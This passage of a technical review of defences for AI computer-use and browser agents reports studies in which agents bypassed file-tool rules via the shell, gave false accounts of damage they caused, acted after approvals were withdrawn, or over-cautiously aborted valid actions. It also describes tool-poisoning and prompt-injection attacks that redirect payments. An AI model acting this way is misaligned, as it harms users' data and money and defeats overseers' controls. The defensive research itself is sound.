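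*MCPTox* (2025) tests tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions that the agent reads before calling any tool. COBRA blocked 1,210 of the 1,223 cases because the attack changed which tool the agent called or what it sent. In the other 13, the honest and malicious calls were identical and only the server's hidden behaviour differed, so the proxy could not tell them apart. COBRA completed 79% of the user's tasks under attack, compared with 100% without enforcement. Most of the failures occurred because the planner did not write a suitable plan.

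The last of the four benchmarks, MCPSecBench, has 17 attacks on the connection between agents and tools. Nine were of a kind COBRA is meant to stop, and it stopped all nine. Across the four benchmarks, Zingrillo and colleagues report that none of the 1,259 attacks within COBRA's scope succeeded. Because 1,210 of those attacks come from MCPTox, the total mostly reflects results on one benchmark.

### Who describes the websites

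The agent sitemap comes from *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a system that restricts what browser agents may do. It checks web requests because rules about clicks are hard to write and easy to evade. For instance, an agent barred from opening a site directly could still reach it through a search engine. But a request to GitLab's address for adding an access key does the same thing whichever clicks produced it.

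Meng and colleagues expect websites' developers or security teams to write the descriptions. They point out that developers already maintain similar files, such as `robots.txt`, which tells search engines which pages to visit. Zingrillo and colleagues are less confident, because some sites earn money by showing adverts to human visitors and may not want to make their operations easier for agents to use.

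In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built interfaces by hand for four test websites and found it hard to describe a site from outside. A discussion forum documented only 16 operations, with none for voting, which was enough for a third of its tasks. A shop's documentation marked the size and colour of clothing as optional, but the order failed without them. With these interfaces, their agent, Baya, completed 77.8% of tasks, compared with 55.1% for a standard agent working through a browser. A standard agent given both the interfaces and the browser completed 66.7%, so roughly half the gain came from the interfaces alone. Baya fixes its plan in advance, but it deliberately does not try to stop untrusted content from supplying false values or steering which branch of the plan runs.

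Software could draft the descriptions instead. MESA, a companion tool to COBRA, explores a site and proposes a list of operations. Its unedited lists covered everything needed for 18 of 26 Reddit tasks and 18 of 25 website tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that adds MCP tools. A gap in the list can weaken security as well as usefulness, because COBRA can't constrain a field that the description omits. Chow and colleagues add that a tool exploring a live site may read injected text, which could shape the operations that agents later trust. MESA's prompts mark page content as data, and its design requires the site's owner to review each list and the user to approve it. Few users could judge such a list, so most of the protection would have to come from the owner's review.

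Nikolić and colleagues avoid this risk in a related task, finding the untrusted parts of a page, by removing all the text and giving a model only the page's structure. The model missed none of the untrusted element groups on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. A similar approach might help with sitemaps, although a model would find it harder to infer what an operation does without reading its button's label.

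### The cost in completed tasks

Zingrillo and colleagues measured usefulness on 361 OSWorld-MCP tasks, counting a task as complete if one of up to five attempts succeeded.

| Model operating the computer | COBRA's planner | Standard agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 30.7% | 33.2% |
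| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 23.5% | 36.8% |

The rows with one model in both roles give the fairest estimate of how much the protection reduces task completion. Sonnet 5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks, and Kimi K2.5 had a larger drop. The small models improved because COBRA gave them a much stronger planner, so their gains don't show that the protection can be added without losing completed tasks.

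Sonnet 5's losses were uneven across applications. Its score on spreadsheet tasks fell from 35 of 47 to 14, presumably because the right steps depend on what is already in the cells. Its score in the code editor VS Code rose from 14 of 23 to 18.

Retries are risky outside a test, so to reduce the need for them, Zingrillo and colleagues had the planner write five plans with different strategies and merge them into one program. With GPT-5 planning for UI-TARS, the agent completed 105 of the 361 tasks on the first attempt, up from 78 with standard planning, while the cost rose from $0.33 to about $0.59 a task.

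None of the websites in these tasks had an approved description, so the proxy restricted only which sites the agent could contact. These completion rates were therefore measured without the detailed limits that stopped the WASP attacks. COBRA completed all the ordinary WASP tasks with those limits on, but that benchmark is much smaller and simpler.

### What the requests don't show

COBRA can enforce limits only on values that appear in a web request or an MCP call. Some shops send only item numbers at checkout and calculate the total on their own servers, so the request contains no total for COBRA to check against a user's $50 limit. The agent can read the total from the screen, but the vision model may confuse the shop's price with one in an advert or a customer review. The $500 limit in the invoice task would have the same problem if the bank's payment request contained only an invoice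 number.

Free text is also a problem because fixed rules can't determine whether a comment is offensive or reveals something private, even though the proxy can confirm that the agent is posting it in the right place. Two of WASP's 21 attacks were of this kind, and COBRA does not claim to stop them.

COBRA would probably also miss the leak that *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* found in data labels, where the choice of branch reveals private information. In that example, a corrupted answer makes the plan send an outsider "1" or "0" depending on the user's private notes. COBRA's constraints would allow either message, since each matches the plan for its branch.

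Desktop programs are the largest gap for an agent that operates a whole computer. An email program may send messages over SMTP, a protocol that COBRA's proxies do not inspect, and a text editor writes directly to the disk. In OS-Harm, 30 of the 51 attacks used channels like these, and only separating planning from the screen stopped them. The invoice task ends with the agent saving a receipt. If it uses a desktop program, neither proxy can check where the receipt goes, or whether the agent has also saved the account details in a folder that outside contractors can read.

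## Confining the agent and covering every route to an effect

The operating system can block effects that desktop programs produce outside the view of COBRA's proxies, because every program on the computer depends on it to open files and network connections. Confinement, also called sandboxing, runs the agent or its tools in an environment where they can reach only chosen files, programs and network addresses. These limits hold regardless of the model's input or output, but they are coarse, and an agent can do a good deal of harm without crossing them.

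### What a check can inspect at each layer

Engineers can confine an agent at several layers, and a check at each one has different information to work with.

| Layer | What a check there can refuse | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Starting a program, or reaching outside an isolated container | Whether a permitted program is doing the user's task |
| Files | Reading or changing a particular path | What the contents mean, or where they go after a permitted read |
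| Network | Connecting to a particular address | What an encrypted request to a permitted address does |
| Browser requests | A particular operation on a website, with its values | Effects outside the browser, or the meaning of free text |
| Account session | Anything the account itself may not do | Whether the user or the agent is acting |

In the invoice task, a file rule could keep the account details out of the shared folder, and a network rule could restrict the agent to the mail service and the bank. Controlling the account session is less precise, because logging out of the bank also stops the agent from paying the supplier.

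A gap in one layer of confinement can make another ineffective. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox it introduces for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, limits both file access and network connections. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys it had read from disk, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

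A sandbox may confine only part of an agent. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not file tools, MCP servers or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points), which run directly on the user's machine. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine confines those parts too, though data can still leak through any open network connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its containment designs after failures at trust boundaries and along permitted network paths.

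### Sessions that end with the task

Under ephemeral execution, one of the six principles from Jones and colleagues, each task starts in a clean session that software destroys or resets afterwards, so a login or planted instruction from one task can't affect the next.

Resetting a desktop takes more than restoring its files. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), which describes environments for training computer-use agents, sets out the steps for reusing a session. The software stops new input and waits for pending saves and background work to finish. It then prepares clean documents and a clean user profile, creates new connections to the display, and checks that everything is ready before the next agent takes its first screenshot. If an editor still has the old document in memory, or a program still has an old file open, the next task can start with stale data even though the disk is clean. *TClone* (2026),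 on copying live desktops, similarly lists what must be copied together: the screen session, browser state, credentials, application memory and files.

Even a perfect reset restores only the machine. If the agent pays the fraudster and the software then deletes the session, the money is still gone. *DeltaBox* (2026), which saves and restores agents' sandboxes, does not undo changes on remote services, such as database writes. It leaves those to other methods, such as transactions run by the service, holding back outputs, or a later action that compensates for the first. *Planarian* (2026) rolls back local and remote state together. But for an agent to try several approaches in isolation, the remote service must support separate branches of its data, which a bank is unlikely to do.

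Short sessions also complicate login. A clean session starts signed out, so either the user signs in for every task or another program stores and supplies the credential.

### Limiting what the browser may send

Inside a browser, the web request is the useful place to check an agent's actions. CELLMATE, the system by Meng and colleagues that introduced the agent sitemap, also sets limits for each task. A site's developers, or another trusted party, write a library of policies for the operations in the sitemap, such as viewing a basket or placing an order below a given amount. A model reads the user's request and the library, but no web content, and picks the smallest set of policies that covers the task. Once the user confirms the choice, a browser extension checks every outgoing web request against those policies, which stay fixed until the user changes them.

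Unlike COBRA, CELLMATE can enforce a spending limit when the request omits the total, as Amazon's order request does. Its sitemap can identify the element on the checkout page that displays the total. The extension saves the latest value from that element because the page disappears before the order is sent. This is more reliable than having a vision model find the price, but it requires an accurate sitemap, and a quick click could send the order before the page has updated. Meng and colleagues therefore slow the agent down between actions.

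The extension can also count requests, which would let it enforce the invoice contract's limit of one payment.

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-hosting tasks. Three models chose exactly the right policies for 94% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of site. They were less accurate when they also had to extract a value such as a price limit, scoring 81% to 97% on 32 shopping tasks. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping basket. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to include the site and realistic constraints, which must have helped. A vaguer request, such as "purchase a coffee maker", gets no permissions because the user hasn't said where to shop.

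For the security test, Meng and colleagues assumed the attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts that carried out the 12 GitLab attacks from the WASP benchmark, including deleting projects and giving an attacker access. CELLMATE blocked all 12. Every attack needed an operation that the policy for the user's task did not permit, so the result shows that the extension enforces its rules even when an attacker controls the agent. It provides little evidence about attacks that stay within the rules. They left out WASP's Reddit attacks because most of them post harmful comments where commenting is allowed.

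A sequence of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300. The model's inference time would hide most of the added delay. The more serious limitation is coverage. CELLMATE does not inspect WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates, and an incomplete sitemap leaves the agent as exposed as it would be without the extension. The design also depends on the agent being unable to open local files or change the browser's settings, which another layer must enforce.

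### Confining tool servers

Tools need their own limits, because an MCP server often runs as an ordinary program on the user's computer with all the user's rights, even if it only looks up the weather. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts the permission system of Android phones to these servers. Each server comes with a manifest listing the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the agent starts the server, the user approves specifics, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container with only the approved privileges. To restrict network access, it looks up the IP addresses of the permitted sites and uses a firewall to block all others.

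Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers by having a model read the code. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so many could in principle read private data and send it away. The researchers then sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and report 80.9% accuracy. That figure is based on few replies, as 17 developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and 74% never answered. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, which allows a more informative comparison. The generated manifest was identical for 28 of them, and most of the remaining differences were missing capabilities. Omitting a capability is safe but would stop the server from working properly.

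The container added a few hundred milliseconds when a server started and less than a millisecond to each later operation. It stopped a malicious server from reading private keys and a doctored Google Maps server from contacting an attacker's machine. But five of the 14 malicious servers taken from public collections got past it. One was presented as a time server, but its description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different recipient. The agent would make those transfers with another tool that was allowed to, so the time server itself did nothing that its manifest prohibited.

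The same problem arises with the fraudulent invoice. The sandbox has to allow connections to the bank so that the agent can pay the supplier. A $480 payment to the fraudster uses the same browser, opens no extra files and goes over the same encrypted connection to the same address as a $480 payment to the supplier. The two payments differ only in the payee, which the sandbox can't read because the connection is encrypted.

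### How agents damage files

Confinement is better suited to file damage, because the operating system handles every read and write. File damage is also common. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They confirmed harm in 158 of the reports; another 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness. An AI agent labelled the causes using definitions the researchers had drawn up from 100 reports, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

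Among the 207 reports with harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% involved overwritten or altered files, 39% deletion and 17% leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover the data. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened.

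Attackers had little to do with most of the problems in the 290 reports. Prompt injection was a cause in 21, while in 130 the model took a wrong action. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory.

The software around the model contributed to 218 reports. In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a rule that applied only to its built-in file tools. In 52, a filter on shell commands failed because it examined the text of the command. Such a filter can't catch every harmful command, since many different commands delete a file, and one harmless-looking build command can run any code hidden in the project. Sandboxes came up in 41 reports. They blocked legitimate work such as test suites, which encouraged users to turn them off, and they didn't protect the files that the agent was allowed to change.

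Public reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people are far more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a session in which nothing went wrong. The study covers coding agents, which mostly work through commands. Still, its explanation of why the safeguards failed is convincing, and an agent that operates a desktop as well as a shell has even more ways around a rule.

### Holding changes until the user has seen them

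Zhong and colleagues responded with YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that controls what happens to files regardless of how the command was worded. The agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, so they can't reach the real files directly. When a command changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows it to the agent as if it were the real one. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as absent and leaves the original in place. At the end of the session, the user reviews the differences and commits or discards them, and the agent can't commit them itself.

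YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent finds something unexpected, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try another way.

A snapshot cannot undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS applies rules to paths before access, with settings that range from "allow" to "deny". Under the "ask" setting, it pauses the program to ask the user about a specific file and refuses access if no answer comes in time. The user can turn the answer into a rule for later accesses. A rule on a path applies to every command that touches it, so an agent cannot get around the rule by using the shell instead of the file tools.

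The researchers built 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation. On its own, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job. One of these involved a deployment script that copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The changes in all three were still waiting for the user's review, so the real files were intact in all 11 tasks.

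OpenAI's Codex asked the user for permission in all 11 tasks, but each request showed the command without explaining the damage it would cause, so a user could easily have approved it.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 98% and 0.9 without it. Codex succeeded 100% of the time and also needed 0.4 decisions per task. Reading and writing large files on YoloFS took about as long as on an ordinary Linux filesystem.

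The damaged projects contained only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file would be hard to miss. In a project with thousands of files, both the agent and the user would have more trouble spotting the change that mattered. Staging would still delay the effect, even if nobody was paying attention. If the notes program in the invoice task ran on YoloFS, the account details would stay out of the contractors' folder until the user committed the session. But a payment made through the bank's website during the same session would go through immediately.

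### Every route to the payment

The shell loophole in the 290 reports is an example of a wider problem. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, but a computer-use agent can often produce the same effect in several ways. A guard on the bank's payment form doesn't stop the agent from using a payment command, and guarding both doesn't stop it from running an existing script that makes the payment.

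Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, turn the requirement into something that software can test. They start from the sink, because that is where the effect becomes lasting, and work backwards to every entrance that leads to it. For the invoice payment, suppose the bank offers five:

```
screen:       payment form ------+
command line: pay command -------+
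API:          POST /payments ----+--> check --> payment ledger
script:       payment routine ---+
tool server:  MCP payment tool --+
```

The resulting inventory has one record for each route, giving its entrance, its sink, the check it must cross and the software that interprets its requests. The connections form a graph, and the next step is to prove that the graph has no way around the check. Write *u_r* for the entrance of route *r*, *d_r* for its sink and *Cut* for the set of checkpoints. The condition is that

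every path *π* from *u_r* to *d_r* satisfies nodes(*π*) ∩ *Cut* ≠ ∅.

Software can test this by deleting the checkpoints from the graph. If the ledger is still reachable from any entrance, there is a bypass.

Routes that lead to the same ledger describe a payment differently. A form has labelled boxes, a command has options, and an API request has named fields. Each route therefore has its own translator, which turns a request into a common description with ten fields. A $480 payment to the supplier might become:

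```
principal:   this agent, for the account holder
operation:   send_payment
resource:    the user's current account
recipient:   supplier's saved account
fields:      reference = invoice number
quantity:    $480
purpose:     pay the supplier's current invoice
data class:  financial
state key:   this invoice
sink:        the bank's payment ledger
```

The translator must fill in every field, including any default the route would otherwise supply silently, and reject any request with a missing field. The policy then evaluates only this description, so if it blocks a payment to the fraudster's account through the payment form, it also blocks one made by a script.

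### A permission that works on one route

In Zhu and Wang's design, an approved payment can go through only by the route it was approved for, even though its description is the same for every route. When the policy approves a request, the software issues a ticket that names the exact route, agent, task, grant and effect. If the agent gets a ticket for the payment form but presents it with the pay command, the software cancels the ticket and refuses the payment. To use the command, the agent has to apply again, and the command's own translator has to process the request.

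Two routes can treat the same input differently. For example, the pay command might schedule a monthly payment unless told otherwise, while the form makes a single payment. If a ticket issued for the form also worked with the pay command, the agent could use approval for a single payment to set up monthly ones.

Issuing tickets separately could let the agent pay the same bill twice, once by each route. To prevent this, every ticket for the same request carries the same key, derived from the task and the request. The first payment uses up the key, so any other ticket with that key fails. Immediately before the payment, the software also checks that nothing relevant has changed since it issued the ticket.

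Zhu and Wang also guard against the leak that Muruaga's forbidden combinations address, including when the agent reads a confidential document on the screen and emails it through a tool server. The document's contents keep a label after the agent reads them. If the agent then tries to email them to an outsider, the software adds disclosure of confidential data to the action's effects and refuses to send the email unless the user's grant includes that disclosure. This rule covers only reading followed by sending. Data that the agent copies through the clipboard or a screenshot would need separate rules.

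### What the reference system was tested on

Zhu and Wang built a reference version with 12 families of effects, including deleting a document, sending a message, granting access and adding an entry to a ledger. Each family has a route through each of the five interfaces, which makes 60 routes. They generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each one through two versions of the surrounding software, producing 3,464 traces, or records of what happened. The effect took place in 960 traces, took place in another 192 after the agent switched route and obtained a new ticket, and was refused in 2,312. All the traces matched the expected outcome.

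To find out what each part contributed, they also worked out how simpler designs would have handled the same scenarios.

| Controls in place | Scenarios handled correctly, out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| A guard on the screen only | 576 |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 |
| The full design | 1,732 |

Of the screen guard's 576 correct results, 480 were legitimate requests that it only had to let through, so it performs even worse than its score indicates. Sharing one policy fixes most of the failures. The remaining 292 scenarios involved a change of route, a change in the data before the effect, or a harmful combination of permitted steps. These proportions depend on how many scenarios of each type Zhu and Wang wrote, so they don't predict how often a simpler design would fail in practice.

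In the mutation tests, the researchers introduced faults to see whether the checks would detect them. In 24 tests, they damaged the inventory or the graph, for example by removing a route, connecting it to the wrong sink or adding a path around the checkpoint. In another 720, they damaged the input to the translators, using 12 different faults for each of the 60 routes. The software rejected all 744. A separate trace checker also caught all 26 deliberately corrupted records.

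These tests cover a specification thoroughly, but they involved no language model, no real application and no attacker looking for a route that the designers had missed. The requests were also already structured. A request from the screen, for instance, submitted a known form with typed fields, whereas a real agent sends a click at screen coordinates. Someone would still have to connect the click to the form, as CSAgent does by tracing the code behind each button. Zhu and Wang have kept their code and traces private, so nobody else can rerun the tests.

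### Routes that nobody listed

The proofs in the paper assume that the inventory matches the real system exactly. If the bank adds a "pay again" button to its list of past transactions, the guarantee doesn't cover that new route until someone adds it to the inventory. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this limit and propose issuing a new version of the inventory whenever a button, command or tool changes, which also cancels every outstanding ticket. This is manageable for one company's internal software but would be a lot of work for a desktop with dozens of applications that update themselves.

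An unrestricted shell is harder still, because nobody can list everything a shell command might do. Zhu and Wang conclude that a deployment should either offer the agent a fixed set of typed commands or leave the shell outside the guarantee. The first option gives up much of a shell's usefulness, and the second leaves open the route that agents used in 77 of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected.

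A tool can also gain a new effect while its name and arguments stay the same, for example if an update makes it forward data to another company. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool operation carry an effect contract, which states what it may read, what it may send and to whom, and what it may change. Software could then compare the contract with the user's policy before each call. They write the general requirement as

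*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧.

*P* is the policy the user approved, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. *E* gives all the effects those controls allow, *α* translates them into the policy's terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In the invoice task, a payment to the fraudster must not appear on the left-hand side by any route.

Zhou and Zhang say that software can check this condition mechanically only if confinement closes the channels that no check covers. A sandbox is therefore useful even though it can't tell one payee from another. If the agent runs in a container whose only network connection leads to the checking software, a forgotten payment script there fails because it can't reach the bank directly. The "pay again" button remains a problem because its request travels over the permitted connection. To stop it, the checking software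 would have to refuse every unrecognised request to the bank, and any gap in the inventory would then block legitimate work.

The bank is better placed than its customers to make the inventory complete. A customer's software can list only the routes that start on the customer's machine, but the bank knows every route into its own ledger and could place a check directly in front of the ledger.

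## Checking authority again when the effect happens

A check in front of the bank's ledger usually compares the payment with an approval the user gave earlier. That approval can be genuine and still not authorise the payment. It may never have covered the payment, for example if the user approved $480 to the supplier but the request names another account. Or it may have covered the payment until a relevant fact changed, for example if the supplier cancelled the invoice before the payment went through.

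### Approvals that failed in shipped products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about cases where the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code acted without valid approval. In 12, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, a standing approval for file transfers on one machine also worked on another. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as an edit to the approved script or a stricter policy. The vendors have fixed all the reported flaws.

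A check just before the action runs that tested only whether the approval was still in force would have missed all 12 scope failures. The check also has to compare the whole action with what the user approved. Most of the vendors' fixes run at execution, but each checks only the one fact behind the bug it fixes.

The advisories don't show how common these failures are, because 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw and the count leaves out unpublished bugs.

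In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced stale approvals in Agno, a framework for running agents. They approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account, then let another payment use up the reserve before the agent resumed. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four runs of this test with each of three models. It also made transfers that the user had cancelled, because it carried out the approved transfer before processing the cancellation.

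The models obeyed rejections more reliably than the software around them. In 300 runs where a person's rejection was visible to the model, no model carried out the rejected action. But when Deng and colleagues replayed 59 public workflows built with the automation tool n8n, four performed the protected action after the person chose "Reject". Three of those did not check the answer, and the fourth recorded "Approved" in the branch meant for rejections.

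### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorisation. At the moment an effect becomes lasting, at least one complete and current justification must authorise exactly that effect. A justification *J* has five parts.

| Part | Requirement | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Grant, *g* | An approval that is still in force and names the whole effect | The user has approved this payment and not withdrawn the approval |
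| Premises, *P* | The facts behind the approval still hold | The bank's record of the supplier has not changed |
| Dependencies, *O* | Earlier steps have finished | The search for a previous payment of this invoice is complete |
| Binding, *b* | The request matches the approved effect | The payee, amount and operation are the same |
| Eligibility, *e* | The agent may still act by this path | The user has not cancelled the agent's session |

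A policy may omit premises, dependencies or eligibility where they don't matter, but it always requires a grant and a binding. The service that owns a fact issues and signs the claim about it, so the agent can cite a justification but cannot create one. For example, the bank signs the claim about its record of the supplier, and the approval service signs the claim about the grant.

Let *c* be the exact effect in the request. Then

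Valid(*J*, *c*) = Shape(*J*) ∧ Trusted(*J*) ∧ Coherent(*J*) ∧ Live(*g*, *c*) ∧ Current(*P*) ∧ Ready(*O*) ∧ Bound(*b*, *c*) ∧ Eligible(*e*).

In words, the justification contains every required part once, each part comes from a source trusted for it, and all the parts belong together. The grant is in force and covers *c*, the premises hold, the dependencies have finished, the request matches, and the path is open. The sink evaluates all this against the state of the services at the moment of the write. If 𝒞 is the set of justifications available, the sink may proceed when

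∃*J* ∈ 𝒞 such that Valid(*J*, *c*).

One valid justification is enough, much as one surviving chain of delegations is enough in VERA. If the user and an accountant have both approved the payment and the user then withdraws their approval, the accountant's approval can still authorise it.

### Why facts from two approvals cannot be combined

Without the condition Coherent(*J*), the other checks can authorise something that no current approval covers. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a ticket in a tracking system when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the change at that version but later revokes that approval.

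| | Approval still in force? | Ticket version it covers | Version current? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | 7 | No |
| Approval 4 | No | 8 | Yes |

Software that checks each requirement separately finds an approval in force (approval 3) and a claim about the current version (issued with approval 4). Both claims are authentic and up to date, so the software allows the change, although no approval in force covers the ticket at version 8.

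The error lies in the order of the quantifiers. The separate checks establish that

∀ part ∃*J*: *J* supplies that part,

whereas authorisation requires that

∃*J* ∀ part: *J* supplies that part.

Commit-time authorisation enforces the second condition by requiring every signed claim to specify the justification it belongs to. Approval 3 then fails because its version is out of date, and approval 4 fails because its owner has revoked it.

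The same mistake could cost the user $480. Suppose the user approves the payment while the bank's record shows the supplier's usual account. The record then changes to the account in the fraudulent message, and the user approves the payment again. After phoning the supplier, the user withdraws the second approval but forgets the first. A system that checks the approval and the record separately would find the first approval still in force and pay the fraudster's account, which is now the one on record.

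None of the 17 advisories involved this kind of mixing, so Santos-Grueiro constructed a case to test it. The software accepted the combined justification only when the coherence check was removed.

### Making the check and the write one step

CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, gathers the signed claims and selects a complete justification before the request reaches the sink. Authority must be checked again after this, because the user may withdraw the approval after the request passes CommitGate's check but before the bank records the payment. Moving the check closer to the write shortens that interval but doesn't eliminate it.

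The sink therefore repeats the check inside the same indivisible operation as the write, for instance while holding a lock on the database. It refuses the payment if authority was withdrawn before the operation, and any later withdrawal comes after the payment has already been made with authority.

Santos-Grueiro compared four arrangements on three small systems: a browser service, a ticket service and a service that tracks agents' branches of work. Each arrangement was tested on 12 effects that the sink should allow and 12 that it should refuse.

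| Arrangement | Authorised effects applied | Unauthorised effects applied |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 | 12 |
| Resource checked again just before the write | 12 | 9 |
| Full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate, then full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |

The last two rows show that the protection comes from the sink. CommitGate adds earlier refusals, an explanation of which evidence is missing, and shared selection logic for services with different policies.

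Shu (2026) obtained a similar result with a related mechanism in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*. In 4,403 cases, an action lost its authority between the first check and the write. The first check alone let all of these actions through. Checking the action and its authority together at the write blocked them all and still allowed all 5,899 valid actions. Zhu and Wang's route-bound tickets depend on the same kind of final check.

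A browser agent's user can't add this check alone, because the write happens on the bank's computers. A proxy such as COBRA's can block a request before it leaves the user's machine, but it can't make its decision part of the bank's database operation.

An exact check can also refuse work the user would have wanted. In one test, five models each sent two ticket changes in a single message, both approved against version 7 of the ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, which invalidated the second approval. LangChain, a common framework for building agents, normally applied the second change anyway, but LangChain with the protection added refused it. That refusal is useful only if the first change mattered to the second. The policy also tied each approval to the whole ticket, so in these tests the sink refused several writes because a field the model had never read had changed.

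### Reservations when two services are involved

A lock works when one service holds both the approval and the record. If a separate service holds the approval, the bank can lock its own database but can't stop the user from withdrawing the approval at the other service. CommitGate handles this with a reservation, which is a signed permission that covers one exact effect, works once and soon expires.

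For the invoice task, the approval service would confirm that the user's approval is valid and issue a reservation for a $480 payment to the supplier. The reservation specifies the approval, the version of the bank's record, an expiry time and a unique number. In one database operation, the bank checks these details, marks the number as used and records the payment, so a second attempt with the same reservation fails.

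The drawback is that the bank doesn't learn of a withdrawal made after the reservation was issued. If a reservation lasts for a time *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of a common time, the bank may honour it for up to

*τ* + 2*ε*

after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a user who withdraws immediately could see the payment go through about ten seconds later.

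Shorter reservations reduce this delay but may expire before the agent can use them. When Santos-Grueiro ran 16 workers from one client program, each changing a different record, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process raised completion to 95.5% on one cloud machine, and nearly every request finished within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded however long the reservations lasted, because its write changed the version that the others relied on.

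*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) avoids the delay by having the sink check again whether anyone has revoked the permit. The sink then needs current revocation information, which a separate bank may not have. When Santos-Grueiro ran Zheng and Yang's system, it refused revoked permits but allowed a change to version 8 of a ticket under a permit for version 7.

Work already in progress can outlast a revocation. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a user who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and another worker can still act on it. In the paper's tests, neither cancelling the task nor blocking new grants stopped an effect the agent had already scheduled. The effect stopped only when the service that would carry it out also refused anything that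 relied on the old authority.

Reservations add little delay for an agent that spends several seconds on each screenshot. The whole path, including the approval service, the reservation and the write, took 47–57 milliseconds. CommitGate added less than one millisecond of that on average, compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy.

### What agents do when an approval disappears

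The sink's check would rarely need to refuse anything if agents noticed lost approvals themselves. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks on simulated services, each run with two different changes. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice of what had changed, or a tool for checking the current status.

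The table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the task complete through an unauthorised effect, with no protection at the sink.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, followed the same pattern, with 17 unauthorised completions in 22 runs without a signal and none in 23 runs with a notice. These figures cover only part of the test because the provider's safety filter blocked the remaining runs.

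The high numbers of unauthorised completions without a signal are partly unavoidable, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those without authority and Sonnet 5.5 completed nine.

A notice was far more effective than a tool the agent had to call on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in 12, which probably explains most of the difference between them in the last column. Notices cannot help when an agent sends the final write together with the preparatory step, before any notice can arrive. This caused 12 of Qwen's 15 failures.

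Models can also be too cautious. In a separate test, they were shown whether a record was still valid and could then only commit or abort. GPT-5.6 Sol committed four of 215 invalid actions, but it aborted all 54 valid ones, saying it needed to revalidate, which the test didn't allow.

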